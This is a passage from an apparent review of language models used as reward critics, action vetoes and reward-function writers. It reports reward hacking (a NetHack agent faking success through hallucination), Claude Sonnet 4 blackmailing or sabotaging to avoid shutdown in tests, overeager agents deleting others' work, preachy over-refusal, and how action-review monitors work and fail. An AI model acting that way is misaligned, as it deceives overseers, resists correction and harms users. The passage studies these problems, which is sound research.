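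P(a ≻ b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

The loss for a pair in which the language model chose a is

L = −log P(a ≻ b)

and training adjusts r to make the average loss as small as possible. If both scores are equal, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If r(a) is higher by 2, P is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If r(a) is lower by 2, the loss is 2.13, so training moves the scores a long way.

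This loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged. But the shift raises the total over an episode by 5 for every step, so longer episodes gain more, and someone has to decide which score counts as zero.

The size of the gap between two outcomes' rewards also reflects how consistently the language model chose one outcome, not how much better that outcome was. If the model always chooses breaking a vase over killing a person, and chipping a vase over breaking one, its answers give no reason to make one gap larger than the other. A reward model trained on comparisons of single events can therefore rank them perfectly and still be unreliable about how many of one event should outweigh another. Wang avoided this by comparing whole episodes, but descriptions of long episodes may be too long for the language model to read.

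### Motif in NetHack

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tested a reward learned from comparisons in NetHack, a computer game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon full of monsters. A single game can last many thousands of turns. They considered whole episodes too long for a language model to judge, so they had it compare single moments, using the game's own messages as captions. These short messages, such as "You kill the newt!", appear on 10% to 20% of the game's screens.

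Klissarov and colleagues first saved screens from games played by an ordinary learning agent at various stages of its training. They then gave Llama 2, an openly available language model with 70 billion parameters, 500,000 pairs of messages from these screens. For each pair, the model wrote background information about NetHack, analysed both messages, and chose the better one or neither. They trained a reward model on these choices, with a loss term that pulls the two messages' scores together when the answer is "neither". Finally, they used the reward model to train a new agent, with or without the game's own reward.

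The learned scores needed two changes before the agent could use them. Messages scoring below the median earn no reward, and the program divides every other message's score by the cube of the number of times that message has appeared in the episode. Without that division the agent got stuck in endless loops. Llama 2's judgements favoured picking up and using armour and weapons, which is good advice in NetHack, but this version of the game gave the agent no command for it. As in the example of the ten vases, reasonable individual judgements added up to an unreasonable total, because the agent kept collecting reward for attempts that could never succeed.

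With these changes, an agent trained only on the language model's reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. The agent trained on both also made progress on tasks that give a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon, where the agent trained on the game's reward alone never succeeded. Larger versions of Llama 2 gave better results than smaller ones. One explanation Klissarov and colleagues give for the method's success is that Llama 2 rewarded steps that usually lead to progress, such as opening a door, so the agent didn't have to discover their value by chance.

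The experiment also has an unstated constraint against killing the player's starting pet, usually a kitten or a little dog. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from taking kills that the player could have scored. The agent trained on the game score killed its pet in 99.4% of games. Although there was nothing about pets in the prompt, the agent trained on Llama 2's preferences killed its pet in 33.4% of games, with large differences between training runs.

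The agent probably spared its pet mostly because it no longer gained points by killing it, and partly because other behaviour earned more reward. Llama 2 gave messages about kicking the kitten some of its lowest scores, but the cut-off at the median turned those scores into zeros, so the agent lost nothing by kicking. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off discards this part of the reward's meaning to reduce noise.

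The constraint also failed when it conflicted with the stated goal. A prompt that favoured gold produced agents that collected 106% more of it, and one that favoured combat increased kills by 150%. But under the combat prompt, the game's question "Really attack the little dog?" was among the messages that rose most in rank. The prompt didn't say whom to fight, and Llama 2 didn't exclude the dog, though most people would have.

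### Misalignment by composition

One task pays 50 points when the agent stands next to the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time, which no earlier method had managed without human demonstrations. Klissarov and colleagues examined how these agents succeeded and found that they almost never left the first level.

The agent had learned to wait, often for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mould and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, so the agent then stood peacefully beside a monster, which might well be attacking it, until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The program that checks for success looks at what is on the screen, so it counted this as a success.

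The flaw was in the game's success check, not in the language model's reward. An agent trained on the game's reward alone never found the flaw because it couldn't survive long enough or fight well enough. The reward based on Llama 2's preferences taught the agent those skills, which it then used to exploit the game's reward. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can lead to bad behaviour when combined. Testing the critic alone would not have revealed the problem. The same could happen wherever a designer adds a language model's common sense to a flawed reward.

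Whether the agent found the trick also depended on the wording of the prompt. Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second version with practically the same meaning. It said "message" where the original said "description", asked for a summary before the comparison, and asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty. Agents trained on the resulting reward went down into the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. Agents trained with either prompt did about equally well at scoring points, so a routine test would not have revealed this difference either. When the researchers changed the check so that hallucinated Oracles no longer counted, the original prompt also produced agents that found the real one, though less often.

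### Constitutional AI

The same mechanism is much more widely used when the actor is a language model. Chatbot developers had been training reward models on human comparisons of replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaced some of the human judges with a language model and gave it written principles to apply.

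Their training has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers prompts that people wrote to elicit harmful replies. Four times, it criticizes its reply according to one of 16 principles, chosen at random, and rewrites it. A fresh model then learns to imitate the rewritten replies. This stage uses the loop of criticism and revision from the previous section, but also trains a model on the results.

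In the next stage, the new model writes two replies to each prompt, and a separate feedback model picks the better one according to a principle. Under one principle, the feedback model has to pick the less harmful reply, choosing what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say. The principle doesn't list any harms, so the feedback model has to rely on its own knowledge of what is harmful. Bai and colleagues generated 182,831 comparisons this way and added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They then trained a reward model (which they call a preference model) on the mixture and used its score as the reward.

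They also changed the labels in a way that softens the problem with the size of the gaps. The feedback model gives a probability p that reply a is better, and the loss becomes

L = −[ p log P(a ≻ b) + (1 − p) log(1 − P(a ≻ b)) ]

which is smallest when r(a) − r(b) = log(p / (1 − p)). A verdict held with 99% confidence calls for a gap of 4.6, and one held with 60% confidence calls for 0.41. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, it was nearly always close to certain, and actors trained on those labels gave more extreme replies. Bai and colleagues therefore moved every probability into the range from 40% to 60%, which limits the target gap for any pair to 0.41. This worked better, although a reply that is slightly better and one that is vastly better now both count as 60%.

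Human judges rated the new model less harmful than about equally helpful models trained on human feedback. It also almost never evaded a question, and explained its objections instead. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Bai and colleagues had told these judges to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were harmless. The other models were trained on older human labels, collected when the instructions probably rewarded evasion.

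With too much training, the actor became preachy. It scolded people who asked harmful questions and added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to such prompts. A kind phrase might well make either of two replies look slightly better, so the reward model learned to favour such phrases, and the actor then overused them. The feedback model compared only two replies at a time and never judged the repetition across many of them. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did using all 16 principles rather than a single one for every label.

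Later work relied even less on people. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) trained one reward model on 97,706 AI comparisons made under very general principles, with no human labels. It trained another on those comparisons plus an equal number of human comparisons for helpfulness, to keep the actor helpful. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls AI feedback a major new trend, since it costs far less than human feedback and does about as well on benchmarks. It also points out that designers can build their own preferences into the principles they choose, even without human annotators.

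AI feedback has the advantage of consistency, but its mistakes are consistent too. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) warns that if the principles are flawed, the method will instil the flaws efficiently and without exception. Human annotators also make many errors, but their errors differ, so some cancel out. If a language model applies the same mistaken reading to 182,831 pairs, it introduces a systematic error into the reward model rather than random noise.

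### Anthropic's 2026 constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a long document that explains how Claude should behave and why. Anthropic's stated reason is that a model has to understand a rule's purpose to apply it sensibly in a new situation. A few absolute prohibitions remain for the most dangerous cases, such as help with biological weapons.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several things Claude should attend to when someone gives it a task. One is "background desiderata", the implicit standards a reply should meet even though the user hasn't stated them and might not think of them if asked. For example, a programmer who wants help with some code would not expect it back in a different programming language. Much like the original proposal, the constitution relies on the model to recognize these standards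 and doesn't try to list them.

Claude models use the constitution to produce training material for later models. Anthropic says this includes conversations where the constitution is relevant, replies that fit its values, and rankings of possible replies. The rankings are a newer form of the 2022 mechanism. The other uses don't involve a reward, and there is some evidence that they matter more.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional test scenarios, the model could pursue its goal or avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, and it did so in 22% of cases on average. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios and used a language-model judge to keep only transcripts where the model behaved well. Training on about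 10,000 of these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%. Selecting transcripts by the score of the reward model used in Claude's regular training was even less effective. The researchers attribute this to the reward model being, like Claude itself, poor at judging what behaviour was appropriate in such situations.

A different use of the constitution worked far better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude then reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it as closely as possible. Training on this small set lowered the rate to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why rewriting improved the training data more than the reward model's scores had.

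This training came before or alongside reinforcement learning, and the improvements lasted through a further round of reinforcement learning. But Kutasov and colleagues do not expect such methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it. They say that a way to ensure the rewards agree with the constitution has yet to be found.

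## Language-model verdicts as a veto on actions

A veto rules out the trade-off in Wang's grid world, where killing one person carried a smaller penalty than breaking ten vases, and it does so without anyone having to decide how many vases a life is worth. If a program refuses every action rated −10, the agent has to go through the vases. If the only route leads through the person, the agent stays put and gives up the reward for reaching the exit.

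Leike and colleagues call such rules side-constraints. They are meant for outcomes so bad that an agent must never cause them, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient. A penalty larger than any available reward can still fail, because an agent with a mistaken model of the world may expect an even larger reward that doesn't exist. A veto also works the first time, whereas an agent usually has to do the forbidden thing before it learns what the penalty is.

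A veto requires someone to recognize the danger before the agent acts. A critic of finished episodes only has to notice the broken vase, but a critic with a veto has to predict that an arm movement will break it. Leike and colleagues considered this extra burden on the human overseer the main downside. Using a language model instead relieves the human but doesn't make the prediction easier.

### Jiminy Cricket

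Hendrycks and colleagues tested a language-model veto on 25 text adventures by the 1980s games company Infocom, in which the player types commands such as "open door" and reads what happens. Students spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelling every morally significant event. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is, from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft a 2 and trespassing a 1. An agent's immorality score for an episode is the sum of the seriousness ratings for everything bad it did to others.

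The games' scores often reward bad conduct. In walkthroughs that experts wrote to reach the maximum score, 17.2% of the actions that earn points are immoral. The researchers used their labels only for evaluation, so an agent trained on the score alone gets no sign that those actions are wrong.

The actor was an existing agent called CALM. In this system, a small language model (GPT-2) proposes commands, and another network learns by trial and error to estimate Q(c, a), the total future reward from taking action a in context c. The critic was RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019 that the researchers trained further on short everyday scenarios with moral labels. It received each proposed command as a sentence, such as "I steal lamp.", and returned a score f(a) for how immoral the action was. The agent then chose between commands using an adjusted value:

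Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

Here τ is the threshold above which an action counts as immoral, and 1[f(a) > τ] equals 1 if the score exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. The deduction γ was 10. Hendrycks and colleagues set τ at 0.39, the level at which the critic flagged 10% of harmless commands as immoral in a separate test.

CALM picks each command with a probability proportional to e^Q. Deducting 10 from a command's Q when the agent chooses therefore divides its odds relative to an acceptable alternative by e^10, or about 22,000, which in practice is a ban. But the agent would still probably choose a command whose Q was far more than 10 points above the alternatives. If the critic flags every available command, they all lose 10 and the probabilities don't change.

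For comparison, the researchers also tested a version that deducted 0.5 from the reward for every action judged immoral. They ran both versions with RoBERTa as the critic and again with an oracle that used the games' labels.

| Source of the verdict | Use of the verdict | Immorality per episode | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Language model | Deduction from the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
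| Language model | Veto | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Oracle | Deduction from the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Oracle | Veto | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The language model's veto lowered immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text gives the drop as 64%, which doesn't match its table. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, but two of them, Starcross and Moonmist, account for about half of the improvement.

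The oracle's verdicts were perfect under both arrangements, yet the agent that lost reward had an immorality score almost ten times as high as the agent under the veto. This supports the case for side-constraints. A deduction larger than 0.5 might have done better, but a designer would have to guess how large to make it.

The critic's errors were the main limit on the veto. Replacing RoBERTa with the oracle, and changing nothing else, cut immorality from 1.90 to 0.13. RoBERTa scored only 63.4% on a hard test of commonsense morality. Given one immoral and one harmless command from the games, it rated the immoral one as worse about 72.5% of the time.

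Not all of these were errors of moral judgement. The critic's score is f(a), not f(c, a), so it scores the command without the scene. "I press button." gets the same score whether the button calls a lift or floods a mine. The oracle had labels attached to the code that determines what the action does. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a deduction from the reward has an advantage here, since it comes after the consequences are visible. A veto also can only prevent actions, so it can stop an agent from robbing an injured stranger but can't make the agent help.

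Current models are far better than RoBERTa and can read the whole scene, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The finding that a veto barely reduces the points an agent earns is less certain, because these agents completed less than 4% of each game on average. The experts' walkthroughs, which complete every game, have an average immorality score of 14.12. An agent that could complete the games would encounter many more points that it could earn only by doing harm, and it would lose those points under a veto.

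### MACHIAVELLI

Pan and colleagues' MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023) has more of these conflicts. Its 134 text-based games contain over 572,000 scenes, and the agent picks actions from a list instead of typing commands. Labels mark deception, killing, stealing and other violations, as well as gains in power and harm to other characters' well-being. *AI Deception* (2023), which summarizes the original study, reports that agents trained without ethical guardrails were the best at reaching their goals but also behaved the worst.

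Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained agents on ten of the games and compared two ways of restraining them. The first, taken from Pan and colleagues, is called an artificial conscience. It applies the rule from Jiminy Cricket during training, with separate deductions for immorality, harm to others and power-seeking. The second leaves the trained agent as it is and mixes its preferences with a critic's whenever it acts:

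π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_critic(a)

P_agent is the probability that the trained agent assigns to action a. Each critic is a small language model that covers one vice. P_critic is higher for actions that the critic rates as less likely to involve that vice, and α is the critic's weight.

| Agent | Share of available points | Violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0% | 100 |
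| Trained on the game's reward | 29.7% | 162 |
| Trained with the artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106 |
| Reward-trained, mixed equally with a critic (α = 0.5) | 15.6% | 100 |
| Critic alone (α = 1) | 11.9% | 95 |
| Oracle | 13.1% | 82 |

The artificial conscience removed about nine-tenths of the violations that reward training had added to random play, while lowering the score by only 2 percentage points. Giving the critic equal weight removed slightly more violations but halved the score, and with the critic in full control the agent scored no better than random play. Mujtaba and colleagues emphasize that their method needs no retraining and can target a single vice. On killing, for example, the critic alone reached 50 on the same scale, compared with 102 for the artificial conscience.

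Mixing probabilities is also much weaker than a veto. If the trained agent gives killing a probability of 90% and the critic gives it 0%, an equal mixture still gives it a probability of 45%.

Steering agents away from one vice can also encourage another. Agents steered away from killing and physical harm tended to deceive and spy more, probably because deception is often a milder way to reach the same goal in these games. *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the same pattern.

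The critics averaged about 89% accuracy, which would not be enough for a strict veto on rare actions. For killing, the data contained about 100 positive examples and nearly 20,000 negative ones. A critic with about 90% accuracy on each group would catch about 90 killings and raise around 2,000 false alarms, so about 96% of its vetoes would be wrong.

One response is to adjust how much the critic's objections count as the game goes on. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the usefulness of each available action from 0 to 10. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also scored each action, each for a different concern such as honesty or fairness. An action's penalty is the total difference between its five scores and those of the safest available action. The system picks the action with the highest value of

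usefulness − λ · penalty

and changes λ after every step. With a target of 5% violations, λ rises by 0.095 after a step with one avoidable violation and falls by 0.005 after a clean one, so 19 clean steps cancel out one violation.

In one game, a 15% target reduced violations from 21.5% of steps to 12.7% and left the average reward about the same (55.5, compared with 54.0 without oversight). With a 5% target, violations fell to 6.2% and the reward to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 for always choosing the safest action. However, another copy of Sonnet 4.5 decided what counted as a violation, so the percentages also depend on its judgement. A target rate also makes sense only for minor, frequent faults, not for serious harms such as killing people.

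### Approval by a second model

Developers now use such vetoes in products that act on people's computers. These include coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands, and computer-use agents, which work through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The simplest safeguard is to ask the user before each risky action, but this may interrupt a long task dozens of times. A second model can give or refuse permission instead.

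In 2025, OpenAI's *o3 cua system card* described a monitor that reads a computer-use agent's current screenshot and pauses the agent if it detects suspicious activity. Google's Chrome browser uses a critic to check whether each proposed action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only a summary of the action, not the web page, so text on the page cannot influence it directly. If the critic rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which can hand control back to the user after repeated failures. In *OSGuard* (2026), the guard has three possible verdicts: allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe.

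OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks internet access. A separate model reviews only its requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approves 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex finds a safer way to continue four times and stops to ask the user three times.

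The reviewer considers the user's wishes as well as the danger. It can approve a high-risk action if the user has clearly authorized it, as OpenAI's *running codex safely* explains. After a refusal, the user can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer may still refuse it.

Anthropic introduced a similar feature for its coding agent, Claude Code, in March 2026 and made it the default on most plans in August. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules let through actions that can't do much damage, such as reading a file. A language model checks the rest in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, under instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, the same model checks again, this time reasoning before it answers. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive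 explanation could lead it to approve something it shouldn't.

The table shows the published error rates. They come from different tests and are not directly comparable.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 9.7% of invented cases of overeager behaviour | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Claude Code, first stage only | 6.6% of 52 real overeager actions | 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
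| Claude Code, both stages | 17% of the same 52 | 0.4% of the same 10,000 |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | 11% of 1,053 planted commands | Not measured in this test |

The second stage removed most of the needless blocks, but it also let more harmful actions through. The 17% is about nine out of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 0.9% figure for Codex depends on users' approvals being correct, but there is evidence that users often approve without reading.

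*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The gap between the testers and the reviewer is probably exaggerated, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also sells the product. Even so, the reviewer may be safer than a person who has stopped reading the requests, although it missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

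### Unstated limits on permission

The category closest to violating an unstated constraint is "overeager" behaviour, Anthropic's term for an agent that understands the goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. In two cases, the user hadn't mentioned leaving other people's work alone. One user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and it set about deleting branches on the shared server. Another said "cancel my job", and Claude picked the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else.

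In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to tidy up some proposed changes, for example, isn't permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The difficulty here is deciding how far a vague request extends, whereas ignorance of what is harmful held back RoBERTa.

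Many of the needless blocks also come from missing information about the case. By default, Anthropic's reviewer treats only the current project as trusted, so it blocks an upload to the user's own company until someone lists that destination as safe. Another guard, *StepGuard* (2026), raised 307 false alarms in testing, 44% of them over harmless uses of sensitive tools. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), checks on a robot's concrete plans raised more false alarms than earlier checks, plausibly because the verbs in a plan sound more dangerous out of context.

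More context can make a reviewing model more accurate. In the robot tests, adding the camera image cut one guard's false alarms on plans from 26.8% to 18.1%, although it also weakened the signal used to detect attacks. After Anthropic gave its reviewer more facts about the project, such as whether a code repository is public or private, the share of invented attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

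Accuracy on one kind of violation is a poor predictor of accuracy on another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect harmful text. It caught 85% of one set of violations but only 54% of cases where planted instructions had misdirected an agent, with needless blocks at about 10% in both. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside stress test in which Claude Code's reviewer did much worse. Over 253 actions, the system let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. The test deliberately varied how clearly users expressed themselves, so it probably contained many more ambiguous cases than ordinary use does.

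When Claude Code's reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a mistaken block usually means one extra attempt. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands the decision to the user. Without such a limit, repeated attempts would make it more likely that even a reviewer with a small miss rate eventually allows an action it should have blocked.

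Anthropic has also removed some decisions from the reviewer's discretion. The reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user's request seems to allow it. Users who want to do this have to switch the mode off or run the command themselves. This rule is the closest these products come to a strict side-constraint. Because of it, the reviewer doesn't have to interpret consent, but only for categories of action that someone has thought to list.

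## Language models that write reward functions as code

A language model can write a reward function as code. The program takes variables that a simulator can report, such as the position of a hand or the speed of a wheel, and computes the number that the actor learns to increase. It covers only what the model included, and the model revises it only between training runs.

### How Eureka works

Most later work follows the method in *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). OpenAI's GPT-4 receives a short task description, such as "To open the cabinet door", and the part of the simulator's source code that defines what the agent can observe. The reward function it writes must report each component of the reward separately as well as the total, and may use only variables that appear in that source code.

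GPT-4 writes 16 candidate programs independently. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran. The system trains a policy on each working program and scores the policy with F, a human-supplied fitness function that measures success at the task. The program whose policy scores highest becomes the starting point for the next 16. A search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task, so GPT-4 wrote up to 400 programs per task.

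Training directly on F would often fail. In the cabinet task, F is 1 if the door is open past a certain point and 0 otherwise, so an agent early in training that never opens the door always scores 0 and gets no information about how to improve. The generated program gives partial credit, for example for moving the hand towards the handle.

Between rounds, GPT-4 receives a list of the values that F and each component took at intervals during training, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. The prompt tells GPT-4 to rewrite the whole program if success stays near zero, and to rescale, rewrite or drop any component that hardly changes, because the learner can't optimize it. When GPT-4 received only the values of F, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

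One of the published programs is for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation:

R = 0.5 · e^(−30d) + 0.3 · e^(−10m) − 0.2 · p(ω)

Here d is the difference between the object's orientation and the target, m is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and ω is how fast the object is spinning. The penalty p(ω) is 0 for ω up to 0.5 and e^(−5(ω − 0.5)) above that.

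To reach this version, GPT-4 raised the 20 in the rotation term to 30, added the spin penalty, and replaced the distance term. In the first draft, the distance term was simply m, so the hand earned more reward by keeping its fingers away from the object.

The spin penalty is still wrong. It deducts almost 0.2 just above the threshold, but only 0.016 at a speed of 1 and about 0.0001 at a speed of 2. An object spinning slightly too fast can therefore avoid almost all of the penalty by spinning much faster. The term is named "angular_velocity_penalty", so someone skimming the program would probably assume it discourages fast spinning.

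### Results against expert rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka with ten kinds of robot on 29 simulated tasks, each of which already had a reward function written by experts. They report that Eureka's rewards outperformed the experts' on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The 83% (24 tasks) includes tasks on which Eureka did only about as well as the experts. The normalized score divides Eureka's gain over training on F alone by the experts' gain. Ma and colleagues limited it to between 0 and 3 on each task so that a few huge successes would not dominate the average.

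The comparison favours the experts because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for their rewards, but it also favours Eureka because F was used both to select its programs and to measure the final result. Still, the search clearly produced useful rewards. With training divided into stages, Eureka also taught a simulated hand to spin a pen, which no one had managed before.

### Constraints that the fitness function omits

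These results show how well Eureka raises F, which captures little of how the robot should behave. For a humanoid told to run as fast as possible, F is the distance gained at each step. In a task where two hands pour water from a kettle into a bucket, F depends only on whether the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket, so spilling water on the floor doesn't change it.

Suppose that eight of GPT-4's 16 programs for the kettle include a penalty for spilling. If the penalty makes the robot slower to learn to bring the spout to the bucket, the other eight will tend to score higher on F, and the next round will start from one of them. The penalty is then lost, even though nobody decided that spilling is acceptable. A constraint missing from F survives only if the model happens to include it and it lowers F only slightly, or if a person sees the result and objects.

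Ma and colleagues tried the second possibility with the running humanoid. They removed F, had GPT-4 write one program per round, and replaced the statistics with a person's comments on the trained behaviour. The first program rewarded speed and penalized falling, and the humanoid moved forward in squat jumps. After the person objected, GPT-4 rewarded alternating legs, which produced a duck walk with the torso close to the ground. GPT-4 then penalized a low torso, and the humanoid hopped on one foot. Each correction led to another odd gait, much as *Nearest unblocked strategy* would predict.

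When GPT-4 revised the program to prevent hopping, it also dropped the penalty for a low torso without mentioning it. The person noticed and asked for the penalty back. A large majority of 20 students preferred the resulting runner to the one from the original search, even though the new runner was slightly slower. Text feedback evidently works for a fault visible in a short video of a single robot, but a person has to supply the missing common sense.

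### Safety instructions for real robots

In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) point out that selecting on F comes to favour rewards without safety terms, because a policy can often score higher in simulation by straining the motors or moving unnaturally. This effect became obvious when a policy had to run on a real robot. The team added safety instructions to the task description and tested the results on a small four-legged robot that was supposed to run at 2 metres per second.

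| Task description | Speed in simulation | Speed of the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| With safety instructions | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| Without safety instructions | 1.83 m/s | 0.0 m/s |

The policy trained without the instructions moved faster in simulation than the one trained with them, while dragging three feet and a hip along the ground. With this policy, the real robot fell on its face at the starting line, so simulated speed was a poor basis for choosing between the two.

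The program written with the instructions multiplies its terms instead of adding them:

R = e^(−|v − 2|) · e^(−5|h − 0.34|) · e^(−5g) · J · e^(−0.1c)

The variables are forward speed v, torso height h, tilt g and the change c between successive actions. J is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise. A robot with a joint past its limit gets no reward for that step, however fast it runs, whereas a sum would let extra speed make up for the violation. The robot could still exceed a limit if losing the reward for that step leads to higher rewards later.

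DrEureka also has GPT-4 choose how much to vary friction, weight and other physical properties during training, so that the policy can cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. With this addition, the real robot averaged 1.66 metres per second, compared with 1.32 when it was trained using a set-up designed by people.

It is less clear how much common sense GPT-4 contributed. The instructions called for a torso height near 0.34, an upright posture, smooth leg movements and joints kept within their limits, and the program has a term for each. For another task, balancing on a yoga ball, the instructions called more generally for penalties on unsafe actions, but they also mentioned jittery or fast movements that might burn out the motors. GPT-4 penalized abrupt and large actions. Even without safety instructions, it had penalized abrupt actions and rotation of the body,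 though too weakly to prevent the dragging gait. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a language model can turn stated constraints into code than that it will supply unstated ones.

### Language to Rewards and Text2Reward

Language to Rewards, another early system, divides the work between people and the model differently. As Ma and colleagues describe it, one language model fills in a template describing the desired motion, and another converts the description into calls to reward functions that people have already written. Their own version of it for the running humanoid consisted of three calls, which set a torso height, a speed and a direction. Engineers can test the functions beforehand, but the model can't express a constraint unless someone has written a function for it. Eureka did much better on the more complicated tasks.

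Text2Reward gives the model more freedom. According to the *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025), the model writes a complete reward program from a goal in ordinary language and a compact description of the environment. A person can then watch the trained robot, describe what went wrong and have the model revise the code. Human feedback is thus a normal part of the method, whereas Eureka's main search relies on F.

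### Faults in generated rewards

Later studies have looked more closely at how generated programs fail. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for small grid worlds, including one where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps added up to a full point whether or not they brought the agent closer to the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. The other common fault was code that didn't match the simulator, for instance because it mixed up the numbers that stand for actions.

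The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent succeeded. In the "revised" column, Haiku could rewrite its program up to three times after short training runs.

| Task | No added reward | One attempt | Revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal (larger room) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in a field of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

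In the lava world, the generated reward was worse than no generated reward. The large gains from revision in the other two worlds came partly from the prompt, which warned Haiku about common faults only in the revised condition. When Wang and colleagues gave both conditions the same guidance and tested three models, including the much stronger Claude Opus 5, they found no statistically reliable benefit from revision.

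Their system also raises an alarm for possible reward hacking when the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. The alarm catches the agent that walks in circles, but it also seems to have caused needless rewrites. In a small test on the corridor task, success rose from 71% to 100% without it. The alarm also can't detect when a robot breaks an unstated constraint, since one that delivers the box and smashes the vase has both a high reward and a high success rate.

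Such cases turn up when people watch the trained robots. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods of reward search, and two of its authors rated videos on whether the robot did the task and whether it did so naturally. Of 67 policies for walking or crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well, so the benchmark's measure of success was itself flawed.

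A more serious case involved a simulated robot that scratches a patient's itch. At one point, a policy that scored well on the benchmark pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Two raters are too few to settle what counts as natural, but this much force is clearly unacceptable. A high score did not guarantee that the policy met the obvious but unstated requirement to scratch gently.

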